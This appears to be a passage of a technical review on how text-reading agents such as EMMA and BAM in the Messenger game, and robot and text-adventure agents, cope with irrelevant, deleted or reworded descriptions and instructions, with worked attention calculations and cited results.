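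Language-model agents are also less likely to resist distractors that look relevant. In *No More, No Less* (2026), one such agent resisted 88% of distractors unrelated to its task but only 50% of those closely matched to it.

### Newspaper sentences in a real game manual

Messenger's manuals are short, and in S2 every sentence is normally useful. A commercial game's manual has many sentences, most of them irrelevant to the player's next move. In *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework*, Branavan, Silver and Barzilay (2014) gave an agent the official manual of *Civilization II*, a strategy game about founding cities, researching technologies and conquering rivals.

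At each step, their agent simulates games from the current position and uses the scores to update a neural network that rates possible actions. The network also picks one sentence in the manual that seems most relevant to the situation, and the words of that sentence influence the ratings. The agent is not told which sentences are relevant, but it gets some help from the game's labels for things such as terrain and units, because 135 of these words also appear in the manual.

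Reading clearly helped the agent, which won 53.7% of games against the game's built-in computer opponent within the first 100 steps, compared with 26.1% for the best version without text.

Branavan and colleagues also tested whether the agent was picking sensible sentences. They could not label the manual by hand, because the relevance of a sentence changes from step to step. Instead, they mixed the manual with an equal number of random sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and measured how often the agent picked a sentence from the manual. It did so 71.8% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from random choice, and 94.2% of the time in the first 25 steps. If all 100 steps count equally, its accuracy over the remaining 75 was about 64%.

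That is a fairly poor score for telling a game manual from a financial newspaper, even though some newspaper sentences contain words like "city". The measure is also lenient, because any manual sentence counts as correct, even advice about roads when the agent is choosing what to research.

The poor accuracy later in the game probably matters less than it seems, because most of the wrong picks came when the text had little influence on play. Branavan and colleagues point out that the manual is written for beginners and has little advice about the later game. After the first 25 steps, their network relied increasingly on features of the game instead of the text. An agent that had the manual for only the first 50 steps won 53.3% of games, practically the same as the agent that had it throughout.

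Branavan and colleagues give no win rate for the mixed manual, however, so this experiment doesn't show how many more games the agent lost because of the newspaper sentences. Playing without text late in the game is not quite the same as playing with irrelevant text, which might mislead the agent. The nearest evidence comes from an agent that received the manual with all its words shuffled. Even with this useless text, it won 40.3% of games, well below the agent with the real manual but above the best agent without text.

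The comparison with Append is also limited because the *Civilization* agent kept learning during each game with the newspaper sentences already in its input, so it could learn from its simulations that a sentence didn't help. EMMA and BAM received their extra sentence only after training had finished.

### Irrelevant words inside an instruction

More recent tests of irrelevant text have mostly used other kinds of agent. In *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) changed the text of 474 games for language models in several ways, including by adding irrelevant sentences, and found moderate but consistent declines. The closest recent parallel to a trained agent like EMMA comes from robotics.

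In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) tested ten models that use camera images and a typed instruction to control a simulated robot arm. One of the benchmarks they used, LIBERO-Plus, had added technical settings to the end of 85% of its instructions. For example, an instruction to put the alphabet soup in the basket might end with "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381". Ide and colleagues deleted these settings and left the scene unchanged.

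For eight of the ten models, the success rate changed by at most 8.2 points, which is comparable to the losses under Append. The other two were SmolVLA, which gained 17.7 to 40.8 points depending on the group of tasks, and a version of it trained further on LIBERO-Plus data, which gained 28.4 to 51.7. The further-trained version gained most on tasks that involved picking up a named object, where its success rate rose from 7.3% to 59.0%.

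Ide and colleagues also added to normal instructions two ordinary words that named no object, direction or action. One model's success rate fell by 76 points, so the strange format of the settings was not the whole problem. The two fragile models were still reading their instructions, since they carried out a different task in the same scene when given the instruction for it.

A trained agent can depend on its text, use it correctly and still fail because of two irrelevant words. EMMA may avoid this because it encodes each description separately, so an extra sentence can't change the vectors it computes from the others. Extra words in a robot's instruction become part of the text the model has to interpret. This difference can't be the full explanation, since eight models coped well with the same added settings.

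Append also leaves every original sentence unchanged. Irrelevant words inside a description, as in "The ship coming toward you, unlike the orb, is a dangerous enemy", would directly change the key and value EMMA computes for that description, and encoding the sentences separately would not prevent this.

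## Deleting the description of an object that is in the game

Removing a sentence lowers win rates far more than adding one. In the Delete test, Hanjie and colleagues randomly removed one of the three descriptions from each manual. EMMA's win rate on the S2 test games fell from 85% to 33%, and BAM's from 41% to 17%. EMMA kept 39% of its original win rate and BAM kept 41%, so their relative losses were about equal.

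The first version of the paper, which used fewer combinations of movement in the test games, has the same pattern. EMMA dropped from 79% to 36% and BAM from 39% to 20%. The standard deviations across three seeds were less than four points, so chance differences between training runs can't explain drops of this size.

### Working out the missing role

A perfect reader would lose very little information, because every S2 game has exactly one enemy, one message and one goal. In the example manual, the ship is the enemy and the queen is the goal, so even after deleting the thief's description, a perfect reader could infer that the thief has the message.

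This inference by elimination still works when the reader is a little unsure of the links. Let $p_e(r)$ be the probability of role $r$ for entity $e$, judging only from what the manual says about that entity. The one-of-each rule then gives

$$P(r_1,r_2,r_3)\propto\begin{cases}p_1(r_1)\,p_2(r_2)\,p_3(r_3) & \text{if the three roles differ}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the reader is 90% sure that the ship is the enemy and 90% sure that the queen is the goal, with the rest split evenly between the other roles. The manual has no description of the thief, so the reader initially gives it a one-third chance of each role. Of the six permitted assignments, the two in which the thief is the message together have about 90% of the probability. The reader is therefore almost as sure about the thief as about the entities that still have descriptions.

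The calculation requires the rule and all three entities at once. The rule holds in every S2 training game, but learning it there doesn't help an agent, because the manual already gives every role. Knowing the rule would help for the first time in Delete.

The deleted line also described the thief's movement, but losing that probably mattered little. In training, each description had a 15% chance of being one that doesn't mention movement, so about 39% of manuals lacked at least one entity's movement. EMMA therefore had plenty of practice at watching how something moves, but none with a missing role.

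### What fills the gap

EMMA's attention weights for an entity must sum to one, whether or not the manual describes that entity. If the deleted description $d$ had weight $\gamma_{e,d}$, the new weight of each remaining description $j$ is

$$\gamma'_{e,j}=\frac{\gamma_{e,j}}{1-\gamma_{e,d}}$$

Deleting one entity's description barely affects another entity that keeps its own. In the earlier worked example, the thief's line had a weight of 0.844 for the thief's symbol. Deleting the ship's line would improve that slightly, to 0.881.

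Deleting the thief's own line raises the weight on the ship's line from 0.042 to 0.27 and the weight on the queen's line from 0.114 to 0.73. The thief's mixture of enemy, message and goal changes from (0.042, 0.844, 0.114) to (0.27, 0, 0.73), so the agent now represents the thief mostly as a goal. Training did little to constrain the two small weights, because they had little effect while the thief's line was present.

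EMMA also computes each entity's mixture separately, so the calculation for the thief doesn't take into account that the goal line already belongs to the queen. The action network receives all the mixtures together and could in principle identify the missing role by elimination. For instance, an even mixture of enemy and goal is a fairly good sign that the missing role is the message. But the network never had to interpret such a mixture in training, and the actual mixtures would often be uneven.

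BAM seems better suited to this edit, since it learns a default vector for each entity to use when the entity has no description. In training, it uses a default only when a clash between two descriptions leaves an entity with none. In the training games with changing combinations of entities, BAM matched more than 99% of descriptions correctly, so it hardly ever used the defaults for the ship, thief and queen. Clashes are common among the fixed trios, so those defaults were used more. But the dog's default can at best reflect the roles the dog had in training, and the test games are designed to give it different ones.

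### Which deletion does the most damage

The three deletions have very different consequences for a reader who can't do the elimination. The agents' designs suggest the consequences below for the example manual, assuming that EMMA links the two remaining lines correctly.

With the description of the enemy ship deleted, EMMA can still clearly identify the thief as the message and the queen as the goal. It represents the ship as a blend of the two, so nothing on the grid looks dangerous. The agent may walk into the ship or fail to dodge it, but it can win by following the usual route, and a ship that chases it moves at only half its speed. BAM could also follow this route, though its vector for the ship's cell would be uninformative. Many of these games should be winnable without inferring the ship's role.

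Deleting the line that describes the message is probably the worst case. EMMA then represents the thief as a blend of enemy and goal, both of which an agent should avoid until it has the message. Nothing on the grid seems worth touching first, so EMMA may avoid everything until time runs out, or go to the queen and lose immediately.

If the goal's description is deleted, the agent can still complete half of the task. It collects the message from the thief and then has to take it to the queen, which now looks to the agent like part enemy and part message. If it fails to deliver the message, the win rate counts the episode as a loss, although the agent earned 0.5 for the pickup. Average rewards would therefore help to distinguish a missing goal description from a missing message description.

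If all three deletions are equally common, an agent that won at its usual rate when the enemy's line was missing, and never otherwise, would win a third as often as it does with unedited text. That would be 28% of games for EMMA and 14% for BAM. The actual win rates are five and three percentage points higher, respectively. Both agents therefore did roughly as well as they could have without using elimination, and luck could explain the few extra wins.

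Hanjie and colleagues don't break the results down by deleted role, though, so the match could be a coincidence. An agent that won a third of its games whichever description was missing would produce the same 33%. The breakdown would be easy to obtain from a trained copy of EMMA and more informative than the average.

### Training on denials

Hanjie and colleagues also gave EMMA a chance to learn to identify roles by elimination. In a quarter of training episodes, they replaced one object's description with a statement ruling out a role it didn't have, so "the mage is an enemy" might become "the mage is not the message". The mage could then be the enemy or the goal, and the agent had to use the other two descriptions to tell which.

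EMMA won on average 67% of S1 test games and just under 60% of S2 test games, with a standard deviation across three seeds of nearly 30 points in both stages. Its win rate on the S2 training games was 88%.

The test kept the same proportions as training, so three quarters of the manuals contained no denial. An agent that won its usual 85% of those games and none of the others would score 64%. EMMA's average on S2 is lower, so the denials can't be the only cause, and at least one training run must also have done worse than usual on manuals without them. For example, two runs at 75% and one at 27% would give about the right average and spread. This fits Hanjie and colleagues' report that EMMA sometimes failed to link descriptions to the correct entities in this experiment.

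The training games look more promising. EMMA normally wins 95% of them on S2, and if it did so here whenever the manual was ordinary, its win rate with a denial must have been

$$\frac{0.88-0.75\times0.95}{0.25}\approx 0.67$$

So with practice, this design can often cope with a denial in a familiar game. Some of that ability may come from remembering the roles in the 44 training games, and it clearly didn't carry over reliably to new games.

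Deletions are harder to handle than denials. EMMA was trained on denials, but deletions appeared only in the test. A denial also names the entity, which gives the entity's symbol a matching sentence, and rules out one of the three roles. A player that can't work out the role by elimination has two candidates left after a denial and three after a deletion.

### Objects that never had a description

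In another experiment, adding an object without a description did not lower EMMA's win rate. At the start of each training episode, Hanjie and colleagues put one of five neutral entities on the grid. The manual didn't mention it, and touching it had no effect. With the extra entity, EMMA won 92% of S1 training games, up from 88% without it, and 88% of S1 test games, up from 85%. It won 95% of S2 training games with or without the entity.

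Like the object in Delete, the five neutral symbols appear in the grid without a sentence describing them. Unlike that object, they were always neutral, so EMMA could learn a fixed way of representing them. For example, if a neutral symbol's query were close to zero, every description would get a weight of about one third. The symbol would then be represented by an even blend of enemy, message and goal in every game, which the action network could learn to ignore.

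If a thief's description is deleted, its query is still trained to match sentences about thieves, and the sentences it matches instead depend on the rest of the manual. Ignoring the undescribed object is also wrong in two of the three cases, when the deleted sentence described the message or the goal. An agent that had learned from neutral entities that objects without descriptions are unimportant would make this mistake confidently.

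Hanjie and colleagues tried a variant of EMMA that scored each word in a description independently instead of dividing a fixed total weight among the words. It did well on ordinary games, but in games with neutral entities it often learned false links that didn't hold in new games.

### Giving attention somewhere else to go

An obvious fix is to let EMMA represent the absence of a description. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) explains why this is awkward with ordinary attention. It considers a task in which the model must output the average of the preceding items when a trigger appears and zero otherwise. Ran-Milo proved that a single layer of softmax attention can do this almost perfectly only if it puts nearly all its weight on a fixed, content-free item whenever the trigger is absent. An S2 manual has no such item, so EMMA has nothing it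 can safely attend to when a description is missing.

*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) gives a formula for adding one. An extra learned score goes into the denominator and contributes nothing to the output. In EMMA's terms, with $s_{e,j}$ for the score of description $j$ after the division by 16 and $s_0$ for the extra score, the weights would be

$$\gamma_{e,j}=\frac{\exp(s_{e,j})}{\exp(s_0)+\sum_{l=1}^{m}\exp(s_{e,l})}$$

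The table applies this to the thief from the worked example, with $s_0=3$ chosen for illustration.

| Weight for the thief's symbol | Ordinary, full manual | Ordinary, thief's line deleted | With extra option, full manual | With extra option, thief's line deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's line | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Thief's line | 0.84 | – | 0.64 | – |
| Queen's line | 0.11 | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
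| No description | – | – | 0.24 | 0.67 |

The extra option gets most of the weight when the thief's description is deleted. It also gets some when the description is present, so this works well only if the right description scores much higher than the wrong ones. Ran-Milo shows that another kind of attention, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't force the weights to sum to one, can solve the same trigger task without a fixed item.

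Evidence that the option helps comes from a very different application, product search. In *A Zero Attention Model for Personalized Product Search*, Ai, Hill and colleagues (2019) built a shopping search engine that represents a customer as a weighted mixture of past purchases. Ordinary attention has to put weight on some purchase even when none is relevant to the search, so they added a vector of zeros that could take the weight instead. Compared with a search engine that ignored purchase history, ordinary attention improved a standard ranking score by 1.0% for beauty products, 8.5% for groceries and 2.7% for health products. With the zero vector, the gains were 2.8%, 9.5% and 4.6%.

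Those improvements are modest, and the comparison with Messenger makes the repair look more useful than it is. A search engine that finds no relevant purchase should ignore the customer's history, but a courier that ignores the thief never gets the message. BAM already has a "no description" state and kept about the same share of its wins as EMMA, though this isn't a fair test of the idea because BAM's defaults had so little useful training. Still, knowing that a description is missing is only part of the inference.

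### Letting entities affect one another

For the rest of the inference, the agent must work out the thief's role from what it has concluded about the ship and the queen. Peng and colleagues built an agent that reads the manual several times. After the first reading, each entity's query also depends on the other entities and on what the agent has inferred about them so far. They designed this for *RTFM*, where the right weapon depends on which monster is the enemy. In Messenger, the same mechanism could in principle combine "the ship is the enemy" and "the queen is the goal" to infer that the thief is the message.

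It probably would not do so without training on incomplete manuals. When Peng and colleagues removed the agent's two penalties, it did no better than earlier agents on full manuals, but full manuals don't require elimination, so this result is little evidence either way. *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues, 2018) provides more general support. Its agent, which let the entities in a scene exchange information through attention, coped better with planning puzzles more complex than those in training, though the puzzles involved no manual.

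By contrast, Zhang and colleagues, who also worked on Messenger, assumed one description per entity and designed their simulator of the game to treat the attributes of different entities as independent. Treating them as independent is sensible with a full manual, because it stops the agent from confusing the ship's movement with the queen's. But roles are an exception, since two known roles determine the third, and elimination relies on this.

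Nguyen and Lee also assume that there are as many sentences as entities, and their attention weights sum to one, as EMMA's do. Their agent uses movement as well as the symbol to find the right sentence, which could mislead it when that sentence is deleted. If the thief's sentence were missing and both the thief and the ship were running away, the thief would match the ship's sentence better than it does in EMMA.

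### Training with deletions

The easiest fix is to delete a description in some of the training games and leave the agent's design unchanged. Training would then reward learning the one-of-each rule, because winning would depend on it. Nobody seems to have trained a Messenger agent this way, so the evidence comes from the experiment with denials and from other fields.

*SCAP* (2026) describes a robot policy trained with random parts of its context hidden. The policy did better than a control trained on the same budget with nothing hidden. It also performed well with reworded instructions, and it switched to the new goal more often when an edit changed the object or destination. This suggests that hiding information in training can improve how a policy uses its text. But those tests changed the instruction without removing anything the robot needed.

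*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) includes examples closer to Delete, in which key words are missing from a robot's instruction. Combining several rewordings of the damaged instruction wasn't enough to recover the intended action. Adding cues from the camera image about likely objects and targets worked much better. In Messenger, the agent has to infer the missing fact from the other two descriptions and the rule.

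A standard network may not learn the rule by itself. Children who know the word "cup" and see a cup next to an unfamiliar object tend to assume that a new word such as "dax" refers to the unfamiliar object. Gandhi and Lake (2019), in *Mutual exclusivity as a challenge for deep neural networks*, tested more than 400 networks on an artificial version of this problem. They trained the networks on 90 of 100 one-to-one pairs of words and objects, then presented the other ten words. An ideal learner would put all its probability on the ten unused objects, but almost all the trained networks put most or all of it on the 90 familiar objects. In informal trials, training on thousands of pairs didn't help.

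The comparison is too pessimistic for Messenger in one respect, because Gandhi and Lake's networks had only learned to give the unused objects a low probability, whereas all three Messenger roles are common in training. If the training games included deletions, the agent would also be rewarded for using elimination. *Deep daxes* (2020) found that networks can show the same preference as children, depending on how they learn and how they choose between candidate objects. So the failure isn't inherent in neural networks, but it would be unwise to expect an agent to learn the rule without help.

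Training with deletions could also teach the agent to remember each entity's usual role instead of inferring it. If the thief usually had the message in training, remembering this works as well as inferring it when the thief's line is missing. A separate "no description" vector for each entity, like BAM's, would make this shortcut especially easy to learn, so a single vector shared by all entities seems safer. The S2 test games would expose an agent that relied on memory, because the thief may have a role there that it never had in training.

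## Replacing familiar words with synonyms the agent has not met

In the Synonyms test by Hanjie and colleagues, EMMA's win rate on the S2 test games fell from 85% to 75%, while BAM's fell from 41% to 8.5%. EMMA kept 88% of its wins and BAM kept 21%. The standard deviations across three seeds were at most 3.4 points, so variation between seeds does not explain this difference. The two agents kept similar shares of their wins under Append and Delete, so the difference is specific to Synonyms.

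### What a new name does to each agent

BAM collects its word counts over 1.5 million episodes, but a new name has a count of zero with every symbol, so all the products in BAM's formula are zero and no entity scores higher than the others. The usual fix is to add a small constant to every count, but then the new name is about equally probable with every entity and cancels out. Either way, BAM can use only the other words, which don't distinguish the entities, so it has to guess.

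Guessing accounts for the 8.5% fairly well. Suppose BAM assigns each of the three descriptions to a random entity. When two descriptions land on the same entity, its rule is to keep the more probable one, which here amounts to a coin flip. The message and goal descriptions both land correctly in one game out of nine. The enemy's description lands on the enemy a third of the time, and otherwise it clashes with one of the other two and displaces it half the time. BAM therefore has the correct route in

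$$\frac{1}{9}\left(\frac{1}{3}+\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{2}\right)=\frac{2}{27}\approx 7.4\%$$

of games. It did better under Delete, where it won 17%, because two of the three descriptions still had familiar names.

EMMA can cope with a name it has never met because BERT has met it. BERT learned to fill in missing words in ordinary text, so words that fit the same gaps tend to get similar vectors. Suppose BERT's vector for "pickpocket" differs from its vector for "thief" by $\delta$, and the name has weight $\alpha$ in the description's key. If the rest of the sentence keeps the same vectors and weights, the description's score for the thief's symbol changes by

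$$\Delta s=\frac{\alpha\;q\cdot(W_k\,\delta)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

A small difference between the two words therefore makes only a small difference to the score. In the earlier worked example, the thief's description had a weight of 0.84. A synonym that lowered the description's score by one point would reduce the weight to 0.67, still a clear majority. One that lowered the score by two points would reduce the weight to 0.42, level with the queen's description, and the agent would probably lose.

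EMMA's training text probably also helped. It often used five or six names for an entity, so the ship's query had to match a cluster of related words. Hanjie and colleagues found that a pretrained encoder was critical even for ordinary games because of the many names to learn.

### The sentences changed along with the names

The Synonyms manuals also used templates instead of free-form sentences. Hanjie and colleagues did not test the same templates with familiar names, so EMMA's ten-point loss combines the effects of both changes.

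The templates could have made the text easier, since the researchers had corrected their typos, or harder, since EMMA had not seen them before. If the templates with familiar names would have raised EMMA's win rate to 87%, the rate for O-Map with its perfect links, then the new names reduced it by 12 points. If they would have lowered it to 80%, the new names reduced it by only 5. Testing a trained copy of EMMA on these templates with familiar names would take little compute, but nobody seems to have published the result.

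BAM's performance fell far more than the new templates could have caused. BAM uses the same kind of value vectors as EMMA, which lost only ten points from both changes together. BAM's links depend almost entirely on the names, so it would still have linked a familiar name in a new template to the right entity.

In other systems, sentence structure can matter more than vocabulary. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) tested a policy that controls a simulated robot and found that substituting words lowered its success rate by 14.8 points, restructuring sentences by 48.0, and adding typos and odd capitals by 28.8. EMMA was probably less sensitive to structure because it had trained on thousands of sentences with different structures, but the robot results are a good reason not to assume that the change of style was harmless.

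### Commands in a furnished room

*Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text* (Hill, Mokrá and colleagues, 2020) tests synonyms more thoroughly, though in instructions instead of manuals. The agent moves through a simulated 3D room, which it sees as a small image, and chooses among 26 actions such as turning, walking and grabbing.

The experiments use two tasks. In the finding task, the room contains two objects drawn from 80 kinds, and the agent has to lift the one named in a command such as "Find a pillow". An agent that lifts an object at random succeeds half the time. In the putting task, the room contains three movable objects, a bed and a tray, and a typical command is "Put a mug on the tray". There are six ways to put one of three objects on one of two surfaces, so a random choice succeeds 17% of the time.

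The agents trained only on template commands, with one name for each object. Hill and colleagues then replaced the nouns with synonyms and collected wording from people who looked around the room and typed what they saw or wanted. For the putting task, the human instructions contained 180 different words, compared with 19 in the templates, and some of the human instructions had errors, such as "Place a toyvehicle on the bed".

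The agents differed in how they turned text into vectors. The simplest gave each piece of a word a fixed random vector and averaged the vectors. Another learned its word vectors from scratch and combined them with a transformer, a network that uses attention to relate words to each other. A third started from BERT's input vectors, which are the same for a word in any sentence, and learned its own transformer on top. The rest used the full frozen BERT, whose vectors depend on context, and either averaged its output or passed it through an added attention layer learned during training. In the version shown below, this layer also received the visual features. The table gives success rates in percent.

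| Encoder | Find: synonym | Find: human wording | Put: object renamed | Put: surface renamed | Put: both renamed | Put: human wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50 | 50 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Random vectors, averaged | 49 | 48 | 59 | 22 | 15 | 39 |
| Words learned from scratch | 58 | 61 | 48 | 9 | 3 | 36 |
| Pretrained vectors without context | 62 | 64 | 57 | 47 | 36 | 55 |
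| Frozen BERT, averaged | 77 | 76 | 94 | 74 | 57 | 49 |
| Frozen BERT, learned layer | 68 | 67 | 93 | 67 | 47 | 43 |
| The same with typing noise | 74 | 73 | 88 | 79 | 70 | 70 |
| People | – | 75 | – | – | – | 69 |

With the original commands, all these agents succeeded 86–93% of the time at finding and 98–99% of the time at putting, so the differences come from the new wording. When both nouns were new, the agent that learned its words from scratch succeeded 3% of the time, which is worse than random choice.

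Five people who had not written the instructions followed them about as well as the best agents did. This is weak evidence that the agents match human ability, because some instructions were ambiguous or named the wrong object, and each person played only twenty episodes.

The synonym test has a flawed word list. More than twenty of the 80 replacement names in the finding task are also the training names of other objects. For example, "pencil" becomes "pen" and "pen" becomes "pencil", and "cup" and "mug" are swapped in the same way. These familiar names could mislead the agent, but they could also help it, since an agent looking for a mug may well pick up a cup. A few other replacements are poor synonyms, such as "flute" for a vase and "flower" for a switch. The scores therefore combine results for new words, familiar words and words that no reader could be expected to understand.

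### Why context and typing noise helped

When Hill and colleagues replaced the object's name with a synonym in the putting task, the agent using averaged BERT output scored 94%, compared with 57% for the agent using BERT's context-free vectors. BERT's output vector for a synonym such as "locomotive" reflects the rest of the command, and the vectors for the other words reflect "locomotive". BERT also learned how to combine words from a huge variety of text, whereas the transformer in the context-free agent learned this only from a few template commands. Because the agents differed in both ways, the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

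A stronger encoder may help further. *TeNet* (2026) generated small control policies from text descriptions for ten simulated tasks, and compared BERT with LLaMA, a newer and larger language model. Both had a 99% success rate with the original descriptions. With the hardest paraphrases, BERT's rate fell to 82% and LLaMA's to 89%.

Hill and colleagues kept BERT frozen because they expected reward training to overfit it to the templates. The learned layer on top could also overfit, though less, and it did slightly worse than plain averaging until they added typing noise. During training, they replaced each character with a neighbouring one on the keyboard with a probability of 1%. "Put a mug on the tray" has 16 letters, so about one copy in seven contained a typo.

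With this small amount of noise, the success rate on human instructions rose from 43% to 70%. Some of that gain comes from training on typos, but the success rate on typo-free commands with both nouns replaced also rose, from 47% to 70%. This is probably because a typo changes how BERT splits a word into pieces, and therefore the vectors it produces. A layer trained on such variation learns to handle a range of vectors for each command, and a synonym's vectors are more likely to fall within that range.

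The results for two replaced nouns support this. If the two replacements caused failures independently, the agent with the learned layer but without noise should have succeeded about $0.93\times0.67/0.99\approx63\%$ of the time when both nouns were new. It succeeded only 47% of the time, so two unfamiliar words together lowered the success rate more than their separate effects would suggest. With noise, the same calculation gives 71%, and the agent succeeded 70% of the time. However, noise lowered the success rate from 93% to 88% when only the object's name changed.

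### Rewording the choices in a text adventure

An older experiment suggests that an agent can sometimes handle new words without a pretrained encoder. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with a Natural Language Action Space*, He, Chen and colleagues (2015) trained an agent on *Machine of Death*, a text adventure in which the player reads a scene and picks from up to nine written choices. One network turns the scene into a vector, and another turns each choice into a vector. The agent uses the dot product of the two vectors to estimate the total future reward of that choice. Both networks start from random weights and receive only the words in the text, without their order.

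After the agent was trained, two people paraphrased the choices and left the scenes unchanged. The agent's average reward fell from 11.2 to 10.5, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.9, so the loss could be due to chance. It is also small compared with the agent's lead over a random player, which scores about −8.

The test was fairly easy, though, because only 18.6% of the words in the paraphrases were new to the agent and it could usually rely on the others. He et al. also left a few single-word choices unchanged because their synonyms were outside the agent's vocabulary. These choices would have been the most similar to Messenger's Synonyms test, in which the one word that identifies the entity is always new.

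The agent also needs only to rank the choices correctly. In a scene where people are fleeing in terror, it estimated −21.5 for ignoring them and moving forward, and 16.6 for looking up. The paraphrases changed these estimates to −11.9 and 17.5. The estimate for the bad choice was off by almost ten points, but the agent would still have chosen correctly. Two simpler types of agent also lost little or nothing from the paraphrases, although they played much worse to begin with. This suggests that the game with paraphrased choices was not a very demanding test of language.

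Zelinka (2018), in *Using reinforcement learning to learn how to play text-based games*, tested a different agent on the same paraphrases and could not consistently reproduce the result. This agent reads words in order, and its average reward of about 15.4 on the original game was higher than that of He and colleagues' agent. But trained copies that did almost equally well on the original game differed widely on the paraphrased one, with some matching or beating the earlier result and others doing much worse. When Zelinka tracked performance on the paraphrases throughout training, the agent coped reasonably well in only one of the game's three storylines.

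This does not refute the 2015 result, because the agents were different. A list of words may even be the safer input, since an unknown word drops out of it, whereas in an agent that reads in order, the unknown word affects how the rest of the sentence is processed. Zelinka's result does show that a good score on the original text is a poor predictor of how a particular trained copy will handle new wording. The game makes this worse because it has few decisions, and one bad choice can ruin the ending. Even a random player finished with a positive reward in about 8% of 10,000 games, so a single good run is weak evidence of understanding.

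### Encoders that change while the agent learns

Hill and colleagues assumed that training BERT on rewards would harm it. Gruppi, Murugesan and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *On the Effects of Fine-tuning Language Models for Text-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using text games that included household games in which the agent puts objects where they belong. They compared frozen language models with fine-tuned ones, whose weights keep changing as the agent learns. They also tested two simpler encoders as baselines, a hash function that turns each text into a vector unrelated to its meaning and GloVe, a set of pretrained word vectors that ignore context.

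The table gives their scores, from 0 to 1, on household games with familiar vocabulary and on those with vocabulary absent from training. The last four encoders are frozen language models.

| Encoder | Easy, familiar | Easy, new | Medium, familiar | Medium, new | Hard, familiar | Hard, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| GloVe | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
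| ALBERT | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| RoBERTa | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| MPNet | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| XLNet | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.17 |

On medium games, the hash encoder scored as well as GloVe with familiar vocabulary but lost about three quarters of its score with new vocabulary. An agent can learn to play a game well without knowing what its words mean, and this weakness appears only when the words change.

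On hard games with new vocabulary, GloVe scored 0.26 and all four frozen language models scored less than 0.20, so these results don't support Gruppi and colleagues' conclusion that frozen models do consistently better. In the same results, an agent that reuses what worked in similar past situations scored 0.42 on hard games with familiar vocabulary and 0.40 with new vocabulary. These games evidently require more than a good text encoder. The new vocabulary also introduces new objects, which may belong in different places, so this test is broader than replacing words with synonyms.

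Those comparisons did not include the fine-tuned models. The evidence against them comes from training curves and from a separate test in which Gruppi and colleagues replaced words with synonyms or more general terms, or ran the text through a paraphrasing model. An agent with a frozen RoBERTa scored about as well as it had on the original text. In *Zork I*, a classic text adventure, the fine-tuned agent's score fell, and the hash-based agent could not score at all.

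They attribute the damage to a drift in word meaning. Early in *Zork I*, "bloody axe" and "kitchen" occur in a sequence that leads to a reward, and fine-tuning moved their vectors closer together. "Egg" and "nest" moved away from "chicken", a word the game never uses. These associations are useful in *Zork I* and wrong nearly everywhere else. The drift is shown in a two-dimensional projection, which can distort distances, so it works better as an illustration than as proof. A simpler explanation is that the encoder changes during fine-tuning, so the rest of the agent keeps receiving different vectors for the same text. The fine-tuned agents also learned the original games poorly, which fits this explanation at least as well as it fits a drift in meaning.

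More recent work complicates the case against fine-tuning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that reinforcement learning preserves a model's earlier knowledge better than supervised fine-tuning (training on correct answers) when both reach similar performance on the new task. They suggest that a model learning from its own current attempts tends to settle on a solution close to its original behaviour. This is compatible with Gruppi and colleagues' finding, because their agents learned partly from stored past experience and a new network chose the actions, so nothing tied the encoder to its original behaviour.

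An agent may also know what a synonym means and fail to use that knowledge. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning on a narrow range of data changes a model's outputs quickly and its internal representations slowly. Kim, Song and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*. After reinforcement learning, language-model agents could still match synonyms to objects but often failed to act on them. Loss of word meaning is therefore a less general explanation for failures on synonyms than it seemed in 2024.

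### A frozen encoder is not enough

The clearest recent evidence of other failures comes from robots that follow typed instructions. *LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides a set of reworded instructions for testing them. According to *CoBoVLA* (2026), models that succeed 97–99% of the time with the standard instructions succeed only 46–76% of the time with the reworded ones.

VLA-Adapter is one of the weakest, which is surprising because its pretrained language model hardly changes during training. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Yin and Zhang, 2026) investigates why its success rate drops from 98.2% to 46.8% when instructions are reworded. To check whether it still recognised the task, Yin and Zhang first compared its movements under a reworded instruction with its movements for ten tasks. The correct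 task was the closest match in 67.5% of cases, far above the 10% expected by chance, so much of the meaning had survived.

Then they ran the robot with a reworded instruction but, just before the last stage of processing, replaced the language model's output with its output for the original wording. This raised the success rate from 60% to 96%. The rewording had shifted the output vectors slightly, and the part of the system that controls the robot could not handle the shift. Typing noise reduced the same weakness in Hill and colleagues' agent.

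Part of the shift came from the language model processing the instruction together with the camera image. When Yin and Zhang gave the language model a fixed dummy image but left the robot's main view intact, the success rate with reworded instructions rose from 46.8% to 61.6%. Their full repair, which uses a separate frozen text-only model (T5) and retrains the control policy from scratch, raised it to 70.9% without any reworded instructions in training. Adding T5 but also leaving the instruction in its original place barely helped (47.3%), presumably because the policy could still rely on the fragile signal.

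EMMA has the arrangement that worked, since BERT processes the descriptions without access to the grid. But the right place to feed in the text depends on the system. With reworded instructions, the robot model SmolVLA scored 13.5% when T5's output went straight to the control policy and 49.1% when it was fed in earlier, where it could interact with the image.

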